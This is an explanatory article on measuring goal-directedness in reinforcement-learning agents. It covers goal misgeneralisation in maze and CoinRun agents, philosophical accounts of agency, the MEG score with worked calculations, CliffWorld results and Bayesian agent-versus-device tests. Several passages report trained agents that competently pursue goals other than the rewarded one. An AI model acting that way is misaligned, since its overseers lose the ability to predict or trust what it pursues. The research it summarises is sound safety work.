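# Measuring goal-directedness and agency in reinforcement-learning agents

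## What goal-directedness and agency mean, and why they are measured by proxy

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. Agency is a broader and more disputed idea. It is roughly the capacity to act, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what it requires. Both ideas come up in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs called agents learn from rewards which actions to take. No instrument detects a goal inside such a program, so researchers use proxies they can observe or compute, such as how far ahead the program plans.

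Much of the demand for such measurements comes from AI safety. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. A competent system with the wrong goal can do damage that an incompetent one cannot. Demand also comes from people who must hold someone accountable for what an AI system does. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) list liability and responsibility among the problems that governance must settle, and warn that a single standard for very different agents would create needless barriers in some places and dangerous gaps in others. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose compulsory tests, insurance premiums and legal ceilings that would all depend on a measured level of agency, though they had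 not yet tested the measure the proposal needs.

People readily ascribe desires, even to simple shapes moving in a film, as the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944. An observer's impression that an animal or a program is pursuing a goal is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### A mouse in a maze

A simulated mouse moves through a small grid maze containing one piece of cheese. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this setting by its states (where the mouse and the cheese are), the mouse's possible actions (up, down, left, right) and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mouse's policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which it picks an action in each state.

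Researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average total reward with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $R$ in a given maze as

$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of that best return. As an illustration, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the cheese lie three moves away. A mouse that goes straight there earns 0.9², or 0.81. One that wanders for two extra moves earns 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so its regret is about 0.15.

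Mice that choose their moves in different ways can arrive at the same policy. A model-free mouse stores a value for each move in each square, adjusts that value after every outcome, and picks the move with the highest one. A model-based mouse has an explicit model of which square each move leads to, and uses it to work out a route before moving. In a familiar maze both may walk the same path, and an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart. If someone then blocks the usual corridor and the block is visible from the start, the model-based mouse can correct its model and go round at once. The model-free mouse keeps heading for the corridor until enough failures have lowered the stored values.

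### Reward, goal and performance

The reward used in training, the goal (if any) that the trained agent pursues, and the agent's success at the task are easy to confuse, but they can differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated mouse trained in computer-generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The mouse had been rewarded for reaching the cheese, but the goal that best fits its behaviour is reaching the corner. It performed well in training and poorly afterwards, although it still found its way through the mazes competently.

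The score alone would not have shown this, because a mouse that had lost the ability to get round walls would also have missed the cheese. Langosco and colleagues call that loss of ability a failure of capability generalisation, and reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that stays competent but appears to optimise some other reward. The two failures can be hard to tell apart in agents that set themselves intermediate targets. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, judging a target already involves judging whether and how the agent can reach it, so one bad judgement may count as both kinds of failure.

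The same thing happened in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues replicated this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Varying the coin's position during training helped in both studies. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

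Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training allows this failure whenever the situations that distinguish two goals are rare enough. For example, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that mouse. The theorem shows only that such a policy scores well enough for training to stop there. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces one.

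We also cannot tell from the reward which other goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour.

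Their agents also had surprisingly consistent preferences. Each training maze held a single object, so training did not determine how an agent should choose between two. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object one score per agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents later trained on a different object kept some preference for the features of the first, so an evaluator who knows only the latest reward function could easily get the goal wrong.

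### What makes something an agent

On the standard conception in philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains it, a being has agency if and only if it has the capacity to act intentionally. The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. For the mouse's left turn to be intentional, a desire for cheese and a belief that the cheese is to the left would together have to cause it.

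The words "in the right way" exclude cases like one from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the man hanging from his rope, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His movement matches his intention, but he has not acted, and a film of the event might look the same if he had.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) tied the ascription of mental states to prediction. To take what he called the intentional stance, one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will further its goals in light of its beliefs. One can also predict behaviour from the physical stance, using a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, or from the design stance, assuming that it works as designed.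 Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

Dennett answered the objection that this is too generous because even a lectern behaves like a rational being whose only desire is to stay where it is. He replied that the stance gives no predictive power in this case, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. In chess, the stance narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. With the mouse, it lets an observer who sees the cheese in a new place predict a route the mouse has never taken, and discover that cheese was the wrong guess if the mouse goes to the corner instead. Dennett also denied that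 this makes goals a matter of taste, because how well the stance predicts is an objective fact, even though adopting it is a choice.

Predictive success can be calculated, and MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better a candidate goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. Most defenders of the standard theory are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realists. They hold that ascribing a goal is appropriate only if the system has internal states with the right content, however good the predictions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the dispute by characterising AI agents without requiring humanlike mental states.

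The standard theory also fits very simple organisms poorly, because they seem to act without representing anything. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) looks for a minimal definition that covers them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) breaks that definition into four conditions: the system has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and chooses adaptively in light of that goal. *Defining Agency* gives examples that meet some conditions but not others. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient's own body but isn't governed by any norm of the patient's. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten needs the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all four conditions.

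The trained mouse does not qualify as an agent so easily. Its policy selects its moves and adjusts them to the walls, but programmers defined its boundary and researchers chose its reward. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent's norms must arise from what the system needs to keep itself going, and they explicitly say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function should not count as a model of agency. That would exclude most of reinforcement learning. The four-part definition from Abel and colleagues does not require self-maintenance and could include even a thermostat, though they argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference the observer chooses.

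### Three proxies

With suitable experiments, a log of the mouse's moves can provide evidence about planning depth, goal persistence and counterfactual sensitivity, but it does not record desires or norms, whichever account of agency is right.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent considers consequences when it chooses. It is a poor proxy for agency, since a navigation app searches hundreds of turns ahead to reach an address someone else entered, while a mouse one square from the cheese needs hardly any depth to get it. Depth also depends heavily on skill. Boddy and Joseph make a similar criticism of benchmarks for AI agents, which mostly count completed tasks and so mix intelligence with agency.

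Goal persistence is the tendency to keep pursuing the same goal over time, despite setbacks, distractions and changes of setting. A commuter shows it when their bus fails to arrive and they walk to another line and still get to work. Persistence alone is weak evidence of goal-directedness, because even a stream keeps flowing downhill around stones. A low persistence score can also reflect sound judgement, when an agent has good reason to give up a goal.

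Counterfactual sensitivity is the degree to which behaviour would change if outcomes had a different value or actions had different effects. For example, someone who buys bread every morning shows it if he stays at home when he hears that the bakery has closed for the week, but not if he goes anyway out of habit. Habit makes this proxy awkward, because much of what people do while driving is habitual and can score low, yet philosophers commonly count it as action. A spreadsheet that picks the cheapest supplier would score high, because its choice changes when prices change.

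Different proxies can also give conflicting results for the same agent. The mouse that runs to the corner may persistently pursue the corner but not respond when the cheese moves, so a score means little unless the evaluator specifies which goal it refers to.

Any such score must also be reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a persistence test gave the same mouse 0.9 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday, with no training in between, the test would be unreliable. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its designers intend. If the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, a count of how often the mouse reaches it could be the same every time without showing whether the mouse pursues the cheese or the corner.

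## Choosing a candidate goal and scoring how well it predicts behaviour

An evaluator first has to decide what the agent's goal could be about. The simulated mouse's goal might concern whether it gets the cheese or which square it ends up in. The evaluator can write either goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but the two functions depend on different features of the maze. MacDermott and colleagues use the term "target variables" for the features that a utility function may depend on. If the evaluator chooses these variables carelessly, every deterministic agent can get a perfect score.

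### The triviality problem

If the utility function can depend on the mouse's own moves, every deterministic policy (one that always makes the same move in the same state) is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to each move the policy makes and 0 to every other move. By this standard, a mouse that walks in circles is perfectly pursuing the goal of walking in circles. The utility function predicts each move correctly only because the evaluator copied it from the moves, which is also the problem with Dennett's lectern example.

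*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that utility functions over whole histories of actions have the same defect. The problem also arises with language models, whose actions are the text they produce. MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing how goal-directed a language model is towards its own output would not be very insightful.

One option is to leave actions out of the target variables. In an MDP, this could mean using a utility function that depends only on states. This works less well when the state reveals the action. For example, a mouse that can step left or right might always step left, whichever side the cheese is on. If the target variable is whether it gets the cheese, it scores zero because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. If the target variable is the square it ends up in, it gets the maximum score.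 The mouse may want to be on the left, but a fixed reflex would produce the same behaviour.

Another solution is to penalise complicated goals. A utility function copied from behaviour usually needs a separate value for every situation, whereas "reach the cheese" needs very few. Xu and Rivera treat a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning it rewards only a few transitions between states. They consider two ways of generating a policy. The first draws a sparse reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and the second draws a policy at random. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the first method produces it divided by the probability that the second does. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to name a candidate goal.

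These probabilities are hard to compute directly, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart and converted its output into the ratio. For example, if the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the reward lottery, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. They tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. This clue could mislead in other settings, because a mouse that has found its cheese may also have good reason to stay there.

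They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B with a training signal from one token, ten tokens or all tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could distinguish the three conditions, even on a second set of maths problems. This is evidence that training on a sparse signal leaves a detectable trace, but much weaker evidence that the trace is goal-directedness, because the experiment did not measure goal-directedness independently.

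Other definitions penalise the length of the shortest program that expresses the utility function. Xu and Rivera describe one such definition, by Vanessa Kosoy, which covers far more kinds of goal but requires a search over all utility functions.

### From a goal to a prediction

A utility function by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do. Real agents make mistakes, and if a single mistake ruled out a goal, we would find very few goals. To handle mistakes, MEG uses an idea from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, such as recordings of people driving.

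The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some differences between these functions are harmless; for example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences change the best policy, but perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited.

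Brian Ziebart and colleagues infer a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour using the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the data. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a fair coin has more entropy than a loaded one. Their method describes behaviour by numerical features, such as distance travelled and cheese eaten. It looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's average total for each feature and is otherwise as random as possible. The algorithm gives each feature a weight, computes the resulting policy, and adjusts the weights until the totals match. The final weights define the inferred reward function.

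The method uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it could know when it made them. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions also includes randomness in the environment. Maximising it would make the predicted agent favour gambles just because their outcomes are uncertain.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal an agent has. To measure how well a particular goal predicts what the agent does, MacDermott and colleagues replaced the list of features with a single quantity, expected utility. For a candidate goal $U$, they take the policy with the highest causal entropy at each attainable level of expected utility, from the worst to the best. This policy predicts how an agent with that goal and that level of competence would behave if nothing else guided its choices.

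Let $\Pi_U$ be the set of all these predictions. The MEG of an observed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and the logarithms are natural. For each decision, we take the log of the probability that the prediction gave to the agent's actual choice, and subtract the log of the probability that random choice would have given it. We add these differences up, average over what the agent does, and keep the result for the best prediction in the set.

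### The mouse example

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese, and it moves towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate goal gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

With a single decision, every maximum-entropy prediction has the same form, known as a Boltzmann policy:

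$$P(\text{towards the cheese})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how competently the predicted mouse pursues the cheese. At $\beta=0$ the mouse moves at random, at large positive values it nearly always goes to the cheese, and at large negative values it nearly always avoids it. The best prediction matches the observed 0.8 probability of going to the cheese, so $e^{2\beta}=4$ and $\beta=\log 2$.

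The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random choice gives log ½, about −0.69. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. (It is a coincidence that $\beta$ for the first mouse is also 0.69.)

A mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five therefore scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. This makes sense if we read the score as the strength of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. Ten runs by this mouse would typically favour the goal over random choice by about 7 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 for a mouse that gets the cheese every time.

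### Computing the score in longer tasks

In a maze that takes many moves, the value of each move depends on what the agent does later. Soft value iteration deals with this by working backwards from the last decision. The value of the last action is just the utility it is expected to bring. For earlier actions,

$$Q_\beta(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s_{t+1},a')}\right]$$

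where $u_t$ is the utility received at step $t$. The second term is a soft version of "the value of the best next action". As an illustration, suppose the next square offers two moves, worth 1 and −1. When $\beta$ is 10, the soft value of that square is almost exactly 1, because the predicted agent will pick the better move. When $\beta$ is log 2 it is about 1.32. The extra 0.32 arises because the method gives credit for randomness as well as for utility. The predicted policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_\beta}$.

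MacDermott and colleagues proved that in an MDP each attainable level of expected utility has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, and that it has this form. An evaluator can therefore search over one number, $\beta$, instead of a whole set of policies. The gradient, which tells the search which way to move, is very simple:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,(\text{predictive accuracy})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$$

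$\beta$ should go up if the real agent earns more utility than the predicted one, because the predicted agent is then not competent enough, and down if the real agent earns less. The known-goal algorithm runs soft value iteration, compares the two expected utilities, and adjusts $\beta$ in proportion to the difference, repeating these steps until $\beta$ settles.

For example, the search for the 0.8 mouse can start at $\beta$ = 0 and add the whole difference between the real and predicted expected utilities at each step. The real mouse's expected utility is 0.6 and the random prediction's is 0, so $\beta$ becomes 0.6. The predicted mouse's expected utility is now 0.54, so $\beta$ rises to 0.66, then to 0.68, and so on towards log 2. With small enough steps, the search cannot get stuck at a false peak, because accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$. For a perfect agent, the best $\beta$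 is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the true score but never reaches it.

The evaluator often does not know which utility function to test. The unknown-goal algorithm therefore represents the utility function as a neural network that takes the target variables as input. It adjusts the network's weights and $\beta$ together to best predict behaviour. This search may not find the best fit, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score that any utility function in the class would achieve.

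An evaluator who cannot inspect the policy can estimate the score by averaging over recorded runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but that holds only if the prediction is fixed in advance. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0. If we watch one run and fit $\beta$ to it, we always get a score of 0.69, because an infinite $\beta$ perfectly predicts a mouse that went to the cheese and an infinitely negative $\beta$ perfectly predicts one that went the other way. An evaluator should therefore use many runs, or fit $\beta$ on some and compute the score on others.

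A separate argument for the form of the predictions comes from *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which proves that an agent choosing among at least three actions must follow a Boltzmann policy if its choices satisfy certain axioms. One axiom is that removing an option leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Real agents may violate these axioms, and MEG can then underrate their goal-directedness.

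### Properties of the score

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG does not depend on the scale of the utility function. Doubling every utility halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the prediction unchanged. If a utility function is simply inserted into the older method, the result does depend on scale. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, that approach gives an average log-probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the same behaviour appears more strongly directed at the cheese.

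The score also stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, just like the mouse that approaches it with the same probability. The score detects behaviour that would be unlikely if the cheese made no difference to the mouse, which includes both seeking and avoiding it. An evaluator worried about harm needs to distinguish seeking an outcome from preventing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the policy earns less utility than random choice would, though they use the unsigned version.

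MEG is never negative, and a policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. The maximum is the sum over all decisions of the log of the number of available actions, so longer tasks allow higher scores, and comparing scores across tasks requires rescaling. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Suppose a mouse has four moves and two are equally good. The best prediction splits its probability equally between those two, so a mouse that always picks a good move scores log 2, half the maximum of log 4. The lower score reflects a greater chance of succeeding by accident than if only one move were good.

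If an agent's decisions cannot affect the utility function, its score is 0, because every policy earns the same expected utility and the only maximum-entropy prediction is random choice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that in a maze with no cheese, wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They argue that because 0 is also the highest possible score there, every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This would be a serious problem if we divided each score by its maximum, but a raw score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence either way, which seems right for a maze without cheese.

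The last result concerns means and ends. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese. The pseudo-terminal goals theorem implies that the mouse's score for the cheese must be at least as high as its score for hunger. In general, if the decisions $D$ tell us nothing more about $T$ once we know $S$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

where each side uses the best utility function over the variables in its subscript. To prove it, take any utility function over hunger and give each cheese outcome the average utility of the hunger that follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction based on hunger is also available from the cheese.

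Evaluators can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome, because an agent with a goal for next week will also look goal-directed about whatever has to happen tomorrow to reach it. But a high score for the cheese doesn't show whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

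One experiment tested policies that act optimally except for a fixed share of random actions. It computed a known-goal score for the environment's reward and an unknown-goal score for a neural network over states, averaged over several runs.

| Random actions | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
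| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But an agent that acts optimally nine times out of ten has a known-goal score of only 2.4 for the reward it is optimising, while a fitted utility function scores more than ten times as much. This is probably because a Boltzmann policy makes fewer mistakes where they lose more reward, whereas these agents are just as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. Allowing for missteps at the edge requires a very low $\beta$, which makes the prediction poor everywhere else. A low score may therefore mean that the agent does not pursue the goal, or that it does but its mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann pattern.

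In the other experiment, the policies were fully optimal, and the task became easier as the goal region grew from one square to four, extending along the top row and the back column.

| Squares in goal region | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score dropped by about half as the goal region grew, though it rose slightly at the last increase in size. More policies do well when the region is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is deliberately pursuing the goal. The unknown-goal score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does.

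The best-fitting utility function may not be the agent's actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues built the last agent to be optimal for a four-square region, but the algorithm selected a narrower goal. In the one-square row, the network should be able to represent something close to the true reward, yet its average score was 34.3, below the known-goal score of 37.8. The search evidently missed the best answer, even in a grid of forty squares.

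### Limits

To compute MEG, the evaluator needs to run other policies in the same environment as well as log the agent's behaviour. Running them is easy in a simulated maze but hard when the agent deals with real customers. MEG also takes a lot of computation, since each adjustment of $\beta$ requires another round of soft value iteration. Both CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues say that exact calculation may be intractable in much larger settings.

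Choosing the target variables is a more serious problem, because an agent that pursues something the evaluator did not think of can get a misleadingly low score. The evaluator must also decide how specifically to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that approaches cheese wants that particular piece or any piece, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

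MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But the result isn't arbitrary, because the behaviour determines the score once the evaluator has fixed the variables and the utility function. Experiments can also answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. For example, we can swap the piece of cheese for another and see whether the mouse still comes. Their objection is strongest for goals that differ only in situations nobody can test.

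They also argue that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can quickly become intractable. An evaluator could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the maze, but the score would then apply only when the second mouse follows that policy.

Even perfect knowledge of a policy in one environment leaves some uncertainty about the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves which changes to a reward function leave the policy the same, for a type of policy closely related to those MEG predicts. One such change, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a lever delivers cheese half the time. A reward of 1 for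 pulling the lever and a reward of 2 for getting cheese have the same average, so they predict the same behaviour. If the lever is changed to always deliver cheese, the averages become 1 and 2, and the two goals may predict different choices.

More generally, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where the evaluator collected it. In the mazes that always had cheese in the corner, for example, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" would have had equal scores. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this to future work. Such tests would help, though behaviour can reveal only so much. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on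 how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if we assume that a world model guides the agent.

### Later work

MacDermott and colleagues planned to apply MEG to the hidden states of neural networks, but two later studies of language-model agents cite their work and score behaviour in other ways. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that measures like MEG equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in ability. Everitt also co-authored the MEG paper. The criticism is partly right, because a clumsy mouse may want the cheese as much as a skilled one but will score lower. But MEG also differs from task performance. Optimal agents in CliffWorld scored lower when the task was easier, and an agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably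 gets it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more direct score, the share of an agent's moves that an optimal policy might have made. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid it could see in full. Its score fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

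Like MEG, this score depends on the candidate goal. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, which the agent collected in 67.3% of runs. The agent's accuracy was similar with the key (76.0%) and without it (74.3%), so an evaluator who scored only the assigned goal would have missed the agent's attraction to the key.

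## Comparing goals with other explanations of the same behaviour

A high MEG score means that a goal predicts an agent's moves better than random choice does, but a simple reflex might predict them just as well. Suppose a mouse walks straight ahead and turns right whenever it meets a wall. In some mazes this takes it to the cheese every time, so reaching the cheese scores well as a goal, even though the mouse would walk the same way if the cheese were gone. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the goal with explanations that don't involve goals.

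Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. These descriptions correspond to Dennett's physical and intentional stances. Both can be applied to any system, so they are judged by how well they work. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone more easily than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire would not explain the curve of the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so even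 a purely reactive system can count as an agent.

### The calculation

Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a small grid where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this grid responds only to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, one of the four balloons or nothing) and its own last move, which gives 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device has one fixed move for each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic devices.

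To allow for noise, each context has its own probabilities for the four moves, and the calculation averages over all possible values of these probabilities. Regular behaviour therefore becomes easier to predict as it continues. The first time a context comes up, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the probability of left is 2/5 the next time that context comes up, then 3/6 if it goes left again, and so on. Six lefts in a row have a total probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 under random choice. Multiplying the results for all contexts gives $M_d$, the probability of the observed moves under the mixture of devices.

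An agent in this grid wants to reach one of the four balloons, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. For each goal, the evaluator works out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation again averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If every cell has just one best move, and the triangle makes $T$ moves of which $T^+$ are best, their probability under that goal is

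$$\frac{1}{3^{\,T-T^+}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

For example, a sequence of ten moves has probability 1/11 if all ten are best moves. With one mistake, the probability falls to 1/330, still far above the one in a million under random choice. The weighted average of this probability over the four goals is $M_g$, the probability of the moves under the mixture of agents.

Bayes' rule then compares the two mixtures. If the evaluator starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely,

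$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

### Five paths through the grid

The results below are negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
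| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Exponentiating the difference between the two numbers gives the odds that the triangle is an agent. For the straight path, the difference is 6.85 and $e^{6.85}$ is about 940, so the odds are about 940 to 1.

The triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. Random choice would score 34.7 on a path of that length, so the balloon goals predict circling worse than random choice does. A device predicts it easily because the same few contexts recur. Four contexts that each came up six times would score 17.7, very close to the actual result.

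On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The odds that it is an agent are still nearly 100,000 to 1, much higher than for the straight path, because a longer path provides more evidence. The posterior probability therefore measures how confident we should be that a goal is the better explanation, not how efficiently or single-mindedly the system pursues it.

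The random path has a posterior of 0.92 for a device, but both descriptions fit it poorly. Over 100 steps, random choice would score 138.6, which is better than either. The calculation compares only these two descriptions, so one can win just because the other is slightly worse.

These tests show how the method classifies paths. They are not evidence about trained agents, because the experimenter could steer the triangle along any path. Orseau and colleagues also extended the method to agents that switch goals midway and left a comparison with human judgements for later work.

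### What the verdict depends on

The starting odds matter most when there is little evidence. An evaluator who initially thought that only one system in 1,000 was an agent would put the probability that this system is an agent at just under a half, instead of 99.9%, after seeing the straight path.

The odds also depend on which goals are listed. If there were 4,000 equally likely goals instead of four, the weight of the magenta balloon would fall by a factor of 1,000, and the odds for the straight path would drop from 940:1 to about even, unless some of the new goals also predicted the path. Adding a goal that predicts the behaviour well can raise the odds instead. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but their four goals are all balloons, so the calculation did not include this one.

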